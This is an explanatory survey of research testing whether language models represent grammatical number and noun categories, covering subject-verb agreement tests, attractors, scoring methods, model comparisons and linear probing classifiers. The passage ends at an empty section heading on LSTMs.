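# Testing whether language models represent grammatical number and noun categories

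## Number, noun categories and the models being tested

A neural language model is a computer program that learns, from a large body of text and without being given a grammar, to estimate which word is likely to fill a given place. Linguists describe text with categories such as singular and plural, or proper and common noun, and researchers want to know whether anything inside the models corresponds to them. Much of the early work, as Linzen and Baroni recount in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), centred on the agreement between a subject and its verb. Agreement is a useful test because English speakers rarely disagree about which verb form is correct, there are usually only two forms to compare, and the correct one depends on the structure of the sentence.

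### Number and agreement

Grammatical number is the singular or plural value that a noun carries and that a verb may have to match. It is separate from number words. According to Kibort and Corbett's *Number*, a language has this feature only if number is recognisable without numerals or other quantifiers. "Keys", for example, is plural with or without "three" in front of it. English marks number on most nouns, on a few determiners ("this key", "these keys") and, to a limited extent, on verbs. Bock and Miller (1991) point out in *Broken Agreement* that English verbs other than "be" distinguish singular from plural only in the third person of the present tense. "The boy runs" contrasts with "the boys run", but "ran" is used for both. "Be" also marks number in the past tense, with "was" and "were". A sentence that tests English verb agreement therefore has to use a present-tense verb or a form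 of "be".

Spelling is an imperfect guide to a noun's number. "Sheep" has the same singular and plural form, so only the neighbouring words distinguish "this sheep has" from "these sheep have". "News" ends in "s" but takes a singular verb, and "police" takes a plural verb despite having no plural ending. Universal Dependencies is a project that annotates grammar in many languages. For this reason, the labelling guidelines in its *Number* determine an English noun's number primarily by the agreement it takes. Meaning is an imperfect guide too. "Trousers" is plural even when it refers to one object, and "committee" refers to several people but usually takes a singular verb in American English (British speakers may say "the committee have decided"). Bock and Miller call the number implied by a noun's meaning "notional" to distinguish it from grammatical number.

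Agreement is the rule that one word's form must match a feature of another. In English a singular subject takes a singular verb and a plural subject a plural verb, which sounds trivial until the subject contains more than one noun:

The key to the cabinets is on the table.

The subject is "the key to the cabinets". Its head, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies, is "key", and "the cabinets" is part of a smaller phrase that only specifies which key. Replacing the subject with a pronoun shows this, because the result is "it is on the table", not "they are on the table". Bock and Miller state the rule in terms of height in the sentence's tree of phrases. The verb agrees with the highest noun phrase before it in its clause, even when another noun phrase is closer.

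A cruder rule, "agree with the nearest noun", works when no other noun comes between subject and verb, as in "the key is", but fails for "the key to the cabinets". Looking back a fixed number of words would not help either, because the material between subject and verb can be any length, as in "the key that my aunt left in the pocket of her old green coat is". A single small word can even change which noun matters. The next verb must be singular after "the toy of the boys", because its subject is "toy", but plural after "the toy that the boys", because "that" begins a relative clause whose subject is "boys". Both openings have the same nouns in the same order, so no rule that looks only at the sequence of nouns can get both right. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used openings like these in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*.

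An attractor is a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, such as "cabinets" in the example. In "the keys to the cabinets are", both nouns are plural, so "cabinets" is not an attractor, and the sentence can't distinguish the two rules because both yield "are". The name comes from research on people, who sometimes produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which Wagers, Lau and Phillips use as their starting example in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*. Speakers make this error even when they know the rule, so a wrong verb after an attractor is, on its own, weak evidence that a speaker or a model lacks the rule.

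### Other categories of noun

Researchers also look for distinctions other than number. These too affect the surrounding words, which matters because a language model learns mostly from those words.

A proper noun is a noun that names one particular person, place or thing, alone or as part of a longer name. This definition follows Universal Dependencies' *PROPN*. All other nouns, except pronouns, are common nouns. In English, a singular common noun usually needs an article or another determiner, while a singular proper noun usually takes no article. We say "the cat slept" or "a cat slept" but not "cat slept", and "Mary slept" but not ordinarily "the Mary slept". Some names do take an article. "The Philippines" always has one, and "the London in Ontario" uses one to distinguish that London from another. Common nouns can also appear without an article, as in "water is scarce" and "cats sleep",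 so a missing article does not identify a name. Most proper nouns also have no ordinary plural, so a set of names contains far more singulars than plurals, and an experimenter who compares names with common nouns may measure number by accident.

"Cat" is a count noun: it has a plural and goes with "a", "two" and "many". "Furniture" is a mass noun and goes with "much" or "some", never with "a" or "two". It still takes a singular verb, which again shows that grammatical singular does not mean "one thing". Many English nouns can be used both ways, as in Kibort and Corbett's example of "a cake" and "some cake". Kibort and Corbett also report the linguist Keith Allan's argument that countability is a property of the noun phrase, and that individual nouns only have a preference for count or mass use. If Allan is right, a researcher should look for the distinction in the vector that a model computes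 for a word in its sentence, because a fixed entry for the word would hold only the preference.

Animacy is the difference between nouns for living beings and nouns for everything else. English verbs don't change with animacy, but some pronouns do, as in "the nurse who" and "the lamp which". In some other languages, animacy also affects number agreement. In Mundari, a language of eastern India, verbs agree in number with nouns for people and animals but not with nouns for inanimate things.

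Grammatical gender sorts all the nouns of a language into classes that affect the forms of other words. In *Number of Genders*, Corbett uses this agreement as the defining test for gender. In his Russian example, the verb "lay" has one form after the word for "magazine" (*ležal*) and another after the word for "book" (*ležala*), though neither object has a sex. According to Kibort and Corbett's *Gender*, every gender system has some basis in meaning, but in languages like Russian the form of many nouns determines their gender. English is a marginal example, with gender only in pronouns such as "he", "she" and "it".

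These categories are harder to test than number because the experimenter has to compare different words, which also differ in meaning, spelling and frequency. An experimenter can replace "key" with "keys" and leave the rest of the sentence alone, but no similar change makes "Mary" a common noun or the Russian word for "book" masculine.

### What the models compute

Language models learn by predicting words. In next-word prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary as the continuation. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. For "the children went outside to play", the model receives the first five words and the adjustment raises the probability of "play". The procedure doesn't label subjects or plurals. Masked-word prediction,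 which the 2019 model BERT made popular, hides words inside a text and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. When tested on the verb after "the key to the cabinets", a next-word model can use only those words, whereas a masked-word model may also use later words, such as "its" or "their", which can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural.

The model represents each word as a vector, a list of tens to many thousands of numbers. Most current models divide rare words into pieces, called tokens, and give each piece a vector, but the examples here treat a word as one token. Training sets the starting vectors along with the other weights. "Key" and "keys" may begin as two unrelated entries in the vocabulary, and any similarity between their vectors, or between those of "keys" and "cabinets", has to come from the words that appear around them in text.

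The first models tested for agreement were mostly recurrent networks, which go through a sentence from left to right with one running summary, the hidden state. At each word the network computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the vector of the new word. It cannot go back to look at an earlier word, so the singular of "key" reaches the verb only if it survives in the summary through "to the cabinets". The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network designed to make such survival easier. Besides the hidden state it has a memory cell, a second vector that it updates as follows:

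new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × new content

The gates are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each entry of the cell, and the network recomputes them at every word. If an entry is +1 for a singular subject, and its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate near 0 at "to", "the" and "cabinets", the entry is still close to +1 when the verb is due. A third gate, the output gate, sets how much of each cell entry passes into the hidden state, which the network uses to make its prediction. An LSTM can therefore store a value for several words before that value affects the output.

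Transformers dispense with the single summary. They are, in the words of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, "the standard architecture for building large language models". A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word of the text and revises all of them through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for word *i* at layer *l*, leaving out some rescaling, as

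h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the word's vector, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds. Researchers call the sequence of vectors for a word, from the first layer to the last, its residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel: whatever one component adds, or "writes", components in later layers can take as input, or "read". Throughout the sections that follow, "hidden state" covers both kinds of network and means the vector for a word at a given layer or moment.

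Attention heads are the only components that move information between words. For each word, a head computes a set of weights over that word and the earlier ones (in a masked-word model, over the later ones too), forms a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current word's stream. A head that gave most of its weight to "key" when processing "cabinets" could copy the subject's number to "cabinets" in one step, however many words lay between them. An MLP reads and writes within one word's stream. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the MLP's wide middle layer. A neuron in a simple MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Such a neuron might respond to plural subjects and raise the score of "are".

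After the last layer, the model turns the final word's vector into a score for every possible next word, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. In the running example, the final word is "cabinets", so its vector starts from a plural noun but has to favour a singular verb by the last layer. A researcher who finds number in that vector must therefore determine whether it is the number of "cabinets" or of the subject.

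### Three questions

The simplest test is whether the model chooses the right form. A next-word model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "the key to the cabinets". This test treats the model as a black box. Researchers can also test whether number can be read from the model's hidden states by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict singular or plural from those vectors. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, calls the two approaches behavioural and representational. Neither shows whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To find out, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the verb changes too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that translating a model's intermediate vectors into word predictions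 can locate where the model comes to favour a number-marked verb, but cannot confirm that the model needs the representation found there. Replacing part of the model's activity can give direct causal evidence.

A model can record the subject's number without using that record to choose the verb. Suppose a model's hidden state contains an entry A, which is +1 if the first noun of the sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural, and an entry B, which records the subject's number in the same way. Only A affects the choice of verb. B affects a later choice between "its" and "their".

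Given "the key to the cabinets", the model has +1 in both entries and correctly prefers "is". A classifier trained on B identifies the subject's number without error, but the model doesn't use B to choose the verb. It still prefers "is" when B is set to −1, and switches to "are" when A is set to −1. In "behind the cabinets the key", the first noun is plural, so A is −1 and the model wrongly prefers "are", even though the hidden state still contains the correct number in B, where the classifier detects it. B does determine the model's pronouns, so asking whether a model uses a representation requires specifying the behaviour in question.

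A classifier can also score poorly on number even though the model stores and uses it. Suppose the model instead marked a singular subject by giving two entries, C and D, the same sign, and a plural subject by giving them opposite signs. A later layer could multiply the two and get every verb right. A classifier that can only form a weighted sum of C and D would get at most three of the four combinations of signs right, whatever weights it learned. Its poor score would be due to the form in which the model stores number.

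## Building and scoring an agreement test

To test agreement, a researcher collects sentence openings that stop just before a verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and notes the two forms the verb could take. A next-word model gets this item right if

P(is | the key to the cabinets) > P(are | the key to the cabinets)

Accuracy is the share of openings for which the correct form is ahead, so guessing gives 50%.

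The test compares only the two forms, so neither has to be likely. After this opening, a model may give most of its probability to other words, such as "and" or "in". Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that a fixed probability cut-off for grammatical sentences would not work, because there are infinitely many such sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. A long grammatical sentence is often far less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical is no better. According to the commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), models trained only to predict words seem unable to make explicit judgments of grammaticality, even though their probabilities reflect it.

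Marvin and Linzen compare the probabilities of two complete sentences. The opening is the same in both, so it cancels out:

P(sentence with "is") / P(sentence with "are") = [P(is | opening) / P(are | opening)] × [P(rest | opening + is) / P(rest | opening + are)]

Comparing whole sentences can give a different result from the simpler test only if the words after the verb fit one form much better than the other. It is also the only option when the error involves two distant words, as in "most students have ever lived here", which is grammatical with "no" instead of "most".

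Masked-word models need a different test. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) gave BERT the whole sentence with the verb masked and compared the scores of the two verb forms in the gap. When using natural sentences, Goldberg left out "is" and "are" because later words can reveal the answer, as "teachers" does in "the women near the door [gap] teachers". Verbs that a model splits into several tokens are also a problem. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. They multiplied the probabilities of the pieces and analysed such verbs separately. Goldberg discarded every verb with a form that BERT could not predict as a single token, which removed 23,368 of 152,300 template pairs.

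### What an average can hide

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. "The key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinets" open such a pair, since only the subject's number changes. Now take a model that always prefers "is" to "are", whatever the subject, and compare it with models that follow two other crude rules:

| Opening | Correct verb | Always singular | Nearest noun | First noun |
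|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | is | right | right | right |
| the key to the cabinets | is | right | wrong | right |
| the keys to the cabinet | are | wrong | wrong | right |
| the keys to the cabinets | are | wrong | right | right |

The always-singular model gets half of the sentences right but no complete minimal pairs, because it fails on the plural subject in each pair. The nearest-noun model has the same two scores, so the difference between the models is visible only in the separate rows. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the pairs right. The first-noun model gets everything right because the first noun is always the subject, which is a fault in the test. Marvin and Linzen guard against this with sentences such as "the bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of the second verb.

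Their own results include a misleading average. On sentences such as "the authors that the minister likes laugh", their LSTM was right about half the time, which looks like guessing, but its accuracy depended on the number of each noun. It was right in 83% of sentences when both nouns were singular, but in only 18% when a plural subject came before a singular noun. The other two combinations gave 51% and 50%. A preference for singular verbs, combined with a tendency to match the nearer noun, would produce this pattern. Both tendencies favour the correct verb in the first case and the wrong verb in the second, and they conflict in the other two.

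The always-singular model scores even higher on natural text. It would get 68% on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues used, because 68% of their subjects are singular. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for singular and plural nouns, or require the model to succeed on several conditions at once. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses the second method in most of its 34 test suites, where guessing scores about 25% overall.

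### Natural sentences, nonsense and templates

Linzen and colleagues extracted about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, each with a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM with 50 units on 9% of them. The LSTM received the words before the verb and learned to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. It was wrong on 0.83% of new sentences.

Most of those sentences were easy, though. A second network that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong on just 4.2%. The difference between the two networks became large when attractors intervened. The full network was wrong in 4.1% of sentences with one attractor and 17.6% of those with four, whereas the nouns-only networks' error rate rose as high as 84%. Small grammatical words helped. Among sentences with one attractor, the full network's error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that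 began with a word like "that", and 25% when the clause had no such word ("the landmarks this article lists here are").

Linzen and colleagues trained this network directly on agreement. When they trained one of the same size only to predict the next word, it made eight times as many errors, 6.78% overall, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Size did not seem to explain the errors, since a Google language model with about a billion parameters still chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

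Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs only to predict words, on 90 million words of Wikipedia, and tried many settings. On the 2016 test sentences, their network did far better than Google's and came close to the one trained specifically on agreement. They credit careful tuning but did not establish which setting mattered. The 2016 failure was therefore specific to the networks tested and did not show a limit on what networks can learn from text.

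Gulordava and colleagues also objected that a network could use the meaning of the sentences to choose the verb. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject. To prevent this, they built nonsense sentences. They took 41 English sentences from a grammatically annotated corpus that met their conditions, including having at least three words between the two agreeing words. They made nine variants of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random word of the same class and form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the network still had to prefer "finds" to "find".

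The model chose correctly in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. Short word sequences don't explain this result, since a model that relied on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 63.4% and 43.4%, and an LSTM that could see only five words at a time scored 70.2% and 58.2%.

The seven-point drop is harder to interpret. With only 41 sentences, each is worth 2.4 points, and the choice of sentences alone gives the 81% a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The drop also combines two opposite changes. When a clause stood between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When the second of two joined verbs had to match the first, as in the example above, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could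 be a noun. Their replacement words were less often ambiguous. In Italian, where they had 119 sentences and also tested people, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5% for the network and from 94.5% to 88.4% for the people. Since speakers who know the grammar lose about as much accuracy on nonsense as the network does, a drop of this size is poor evidence that the network relies on meaning.

Marvin and Linzen built their sentences from templates. Each template is a sequence of slots, such as "the", a singular noun and a singular verb, with a short list of words for each slot, and a program generates every combination. This produced about 350,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, including constructions that are rare in text, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. Natural sentences are not balanced in this way, and the automatic parsers that researchers use to find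 the hard ones make more mistakes as sentences become more complex. However, the templates use a tiny vocabulary. With animate subjects, the main verbs are "laugh", "swim", "smile" and "be".

The choice of sentences can matter as much as the choice of network. Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM with the same size and corpus as Gulordava's, and it was right on only 57% of sentences like "the farmer near the parents smiles".

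### From LSTMs to current models

Transformers soon did much better on the same templates. The table gives the percentage correct for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, for the smaller version of BERT in Goldberg's experiment, and for GPT-2 XL, a next-word transformer that Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tested in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. The last column gives the percentage correct for people Marvin and Linzen recruited online.

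| Sentence type | LSTM | BERT | GPT-2 XL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 83 | 89 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 | 96 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims (choice of "swims") | 50 | 89 | 99 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims (choice of "love") | 84 | 95 | 98 | 78 |

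The columns are not strictly comparable. Goldberg warns of this for BERT, which was trained on more text, uses the words after the verb and was not tested on some of the items. But GPT-2 XL doesn't use later words, and it still scores higher than the people on the three hardest types. BERT also did well on the older tests. It was right in 96% to 97% of the Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors, and its two versions scored 83% and 80% on the English nonsense sentences. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested four kinds of agreement in 26 languages and found that BERT chose the right form in 94.3% of cases, though its accuracy was much lower in a handful of languages.

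Simple templates can therefore no longer tell a good model from a better one. By 2025, Michaelov and Arnett could write that researchers almost take it for granted that language models produce grammatical text. Interest has shifted to sentences that people find hard too, especially those with one clause inside another:

The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old.

The verb "visits" must be singular to match its subject, "cyclist", but there are plural nouns on both sides of "cyclist". In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues found that transformers were almost perfect at agreement when the inner subject and verb were close together. When a phrase like "by the trees" separated them, accuracy fell below chance on this combination of plural, singular and plural nouns.

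Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objects that the comparison with people was unequal. The people had instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after each answer, while the models had no preparation. Without preparation, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, also did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. But after two correct example sentences, both of the easier short type, it made fewer errors than the people in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate stayed below 10% in every condition. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have been near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after practice.

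Two short examples can hardly teach a model a long construction that they don't contain. More likely, they indicate that the next sentences will be careful and correct, which isn't a safe assumption about internet text. The two experiments still differ in that the people judged Italian sentences and the models completed English ones. Even so, a low score without examples is weak evidence that a large model can't handle a construction.

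### Which verb and which noun

In Marvin and Linzen's simplest condition, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims". They suggest that the network may have learned the number of rare verbs less well, or that its probability estimates are less reliable for unlikely words. Either way, the score depends on which verbs the experimenter picks.

Newman and colleagues turned this observation into two new scores. Suppose that only four words can follow "the keys to the cabinet", and that a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test with "be" alone gives full marks. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is ahead, here one out of two, or 0.5. The model-weighted score is

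sum of P(correct forms) / [sum of P(correct forms) + sum of P(incorrect forms)] = (0.6 + 0.1) / 1.0 = 0.7

The score weighted by the model's probabilities is the chance that a verb drawn from its predictions will agree with the subject. The equally weighted score measures whether the model can apply the agreement rule to any given verb, likely or not.

They computed both scores with around a thousand verbs per model. For GPT-2 XL on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "the farmer near the parents smiles", the standard score of 96% fell to 76% when all verbs were weighted equally. On verbs to which the models gave low probability, scores fell by up to 40%. A small set of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "the pilots that the executive ___ are tall", BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", but the verbs it rated most probable, such as "controls"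 and "employs", all had the right form. The model-weighted score is enough for judging the quality of a model's writing, but a researcher testing whether the model has a general rule should look at the equally weighted score.

Scores also vary from noun to noun. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of nouns for people and animals in ten templates, six on verb agreement and four on pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". For each noun they averaged log P(grammatical version) − log P(ungrammatical version) over 500 sentences. Nouns that scored high in one template tended to score high in others. Nouns that scored high in one model also tended to score high in other models, with a significant positive correlation in 24 of 30 comparisons between pairs of models.

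The obvious explanation is that models know common nouns better, and it turned out to be wrong. Frequency accounted for no more than 0.1% of the variation, across nouns that ranged from about a hundred occurrences to about a million. Yu and colleagues then added an invented noun, "wug", to GPT-2 and BERT and trained them on five sentences that showed its number. Five sentences of the more informative types were enough for results broadly similar to those for real nouns. If number is so easy to learn, common nouns ought to be nearly perfect, and the study leaves it unexplained why some are not. (The score measures how strongly a model prefers the right form. A noun can score low even if the model always chooses correctly.)

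Word rarity does seem to matter for small recurrent networks. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) excluded five of their 32 items because the networks failed on them even without an attractor, and four of those five contained unusually rare words. The results of a test that uses only a dozen nouns may therefore reflect how the network handles those nouns rather than agreement in general.

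### Syntax or shortcuts

Researchers disagree about what the scores show about grammar. Some think a model that chooses the right verb across attractors has learned something about sentence structure. Others think it has learned shortcuts based on word order, frequency or typical clause length, which usually produce the right verb without identifying the subject.

Linzen and Leonard found that LSTMs used a shortcut. They gave people and networks the same sentence openings, such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers" and, with a relative clause, "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers". The networks had been trained directly on agreement, as in the 2016 study. Both people and networks made more errors when the subject and the later noun, called the attractor, differed in number, especially when the subject was singular. But when the attractor was inside a relative clause, people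 made slightly fewer errors and the networks made many more. Adding a second attractor increased the networks' errors but did not change people's.

Linzen and Leonard found the cause by making relative clauses longer. The next verb after "the lion that the tigers" is plural because its subject is "tigers". It is still plural after "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers", where "tigers" is still the word right before it. But as the clauses got longer, the networks more often chose a singular verb to agree with "lion". They had learned that relative clauses are usually short, so after several words they behaved as if the clause had ended, although English grammar has no such rule.

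Models also use shortcuts during training. Michaelov and Arnett tracked models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten differently initialised copies of each size. At first the models preferred the more frequent form of a verb, such as "is" over "are", whatever the subject. Next they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so their accuracy fell on sentences like "the athlete near the bikes is" and rose for plural subjects with no singular attractor. After that they improved on all sentence types. These stages were barely visible in the average over all sentences. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models may simply be using longer and longer stretches of text, but leave open whether they eventually learn something more general. The study covers only English sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases.

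Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, tested which of two rules a transformer learns when its training examples fit both. They trained small transformers to turn past-tense sentences into the present, using only subjects without a modifier, so that "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun" gave the same answers. Then they tested sentences such as "my newt near the elephants ran". The transformers systematically produced "run", which agrees with "elephants". Petty and Frank conclude that large models succeed on grammar tests because of their training text, not because of a built-in bias towards sentence structure. The result does not show that large models follow the most recent noun, because ordinary text contains many sentences in which that rule fails.

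Researchers can supply grammatical structure to a model whose architecture doesn't favour it. Kuncoro and colleagues (2018) argued for this in "LSTMs can learn syntax-sensitive dependencies well, but modeling structure makes them better". Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on equal amounts of text and found that one model trained with parsed sentences matched a sequential model that had about 100 times as much text. This could support the view that plain networks rely on shortcuts, since they seem to miss something that the trees provide. The best scores in the same study, however, came from GPT-2 XL, which had no trees and far more text. Models seem to need less text when given explicit structure, but they can do well on these tests without it.

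Lampinen's experiments are the best evidence for the other side. When Lampinen inserted two more plural phrases directly before the verb in the nested sentences, Chinchilla's errors rose only modestly. They rose more when an additional plural noun at the beginning made the nesting one level deeper. A model that relied on nearby nouns should have shown the opposite pattern. Together with the results on nonsense sentences, this rules out the simplest shortcuts for large transformers, though perhaps not a subtler one that nobody has tested yet. The LSTMs that made errors with long relative clauses were small networks from 2018. And a difference between human and network errors shows only that the network doesn't process sentences as people do; it may still have learned sentence structure in some other way.

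No agreement score would persuade some critics that language models are useful to linguistics. In 2025 Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald published an article that urged linguists to "stop worrying and love the language models", and it drew many commentaries. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the models are useless for linguistics because they analyse flat strings of words and need vast amounts of data, while the human language system grows from little input and can tell real languages from impossible ones. *Large language models have learned to use language* replies that it is unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the models' usefulness for studying human language and propose a broader research programme that takes up the critics' concerns.

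Experiments can test the objection about data, and for agreement it looks weak. Michaelov and Arnett cite several studies in which models learned simple subject-verb agreement from about as much text as a person encounters. Even perfect accuracy would not answer the objection about strings, because on the critics' view a model could choose every verb correctly and still have nothing to do with the human language system.

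## Training a classifier to read number from hidden states

An agreement test shows which verb a model prefers, but not what its hidden states contain. To find out whether they encode grammatical number, researchers train a probe, which is a classifier that predicts number from the hidden states. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021) calls the basic idea simple in *Probing Classifiers*.

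Researchers also call probes diagnostic classifiers. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, applied them to networks that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. For each hypothesis about how a network did this, they derived what its hidden states should contain at every step and trained classifiers to check whether they did. For subject-verb agreement, the hypothesis is that the network keeps track of the subject's number until it reaches the verb.

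### Choosing the label, the word and the layer

The researcher first has to decide what the probe should predict. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word "cabinet" is singular but the verb after it is plural. A probe reading the hidden state at "cabinet" only has to recognise a singular noun to predict that word's own number, but it needs information from "keys" to predict the verb's number.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained two probes on BERT's hidden states. One predicted, from the hidden state at a masked verb, whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural verb. The other predicted the number of a visible verb from that verb's own hidden state. BERT often chose the wrong form of a verb when the competing form was much more common, but the visible-verb probe's error rate didn't depend on the two forms' relative frequency. BERT therefore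 got some verbs wrong even though it had the number of each form available.

The researcher next chooses which word's hidden state the probe will use. If the model splits that word into several tokens, the researcher usually takes the last one. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) compared the first and last tokens on 247 tasks in 42 languages in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, and the last was better in 98% of the tasks. In a next-word model, the last token is also preferable because only its vector can draw on the whole word. For the same reason, the sentence's final token suits a label that describes the whole sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used that token to predict whether a sentence was grammatical in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*.

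Every layer has its own vector for the word. Acs and colleagues let the probe learn a weighted sum of all the layers, which gives one score per model but makes it harder to see where the information is. Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of recent Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. They picked the best layer, usually one in the middle, using a development set, which is a group of examples kept apart from the training and test examples. If they had used the test sentences to choose among dozens of layers, the chosen layer's score could have been high partly by chance.

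### Collecting and splitting the data

The researcher then runs the model on labelled sentences and stores the chosen vector for each. The division of these examples into training and test sets matters because if "keys" occurs in both, the probe can learn that vectors resembling the one for "keys" have the label "plural". It would then do well on the test without having found anything that plural nouns have in common.

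In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues probed for the subject's number using data in which no subject noun appeared in both the training and test sets. Acs and colleagues applied the same rule to all their target words, with 2,000 training, 200 development and 200 test sentences per task. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) split the data by dictionary form, so "key" and "keys" always end up in the same set.

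Testing on unseen nouns does not remove every shortcut, because the words of a natural sentence tend to share a number. In "the students forgot their books", both "their" and "books" suggest a plural subject. Conneau and colleagues found that the subject's number was also the majority number in 75.9% of their test sentences. A simple classifier that used only which words each sentence contained, and was not trained on the test sentences' subject nouns, was still right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

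A probe's accuracy therefore needs a comparison. Acs and colleagues report that probes for the grammatical number of nouns, averaged over 37 languages, reached 93.5% accuracy on multilingual BERT and 95.1% on XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual masked-word model. A small LSTM that read the same sentences letter by letter, trained only on the 2,000 examples, reached 88.9%. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore be achieved from spelling alone, and what the large models had learned from their training text added about five or six percentage points.

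### Fitting a linear probe

The usual probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(singular) = sigmoid(w·r + b)

Here r is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that the hidden state has only two entries, r = (2, 1), and that the probe has learned w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. Then

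w·r + b = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 = 2

p(singular) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88

and the probe predicts "singular", since 0.88 is above 0.5.

The error on an example is −log p(correct label). If the noun is singular, the error is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If it is plural, the error is −log 0.12 = 2.13. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average error on the training examples. Wang and colleagues, like most researchers, add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. They use the development set to choose the strength of the penalty.

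The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and only a vector's position along that direction affects the prediction. The vector (6, −2) gives 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2, the same sum as (2, 1), and hence the same prediction of 0.88. Two nouns can therefore differ in meaning, spelling and frequency and still get the same prediction. When such a probe succeeds on unseen nouns, number has a linear encoding, meaning that a weighted sum of the hidden state's components can recover it.

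A probe with a layer of neurons between input and output can also detect encodings that a weighted sum cannot, but in practice this adds little for number and similar features. Acs and colleagues found that linear and non-linear probes gave similar results.

### Tracking number through an LSTM

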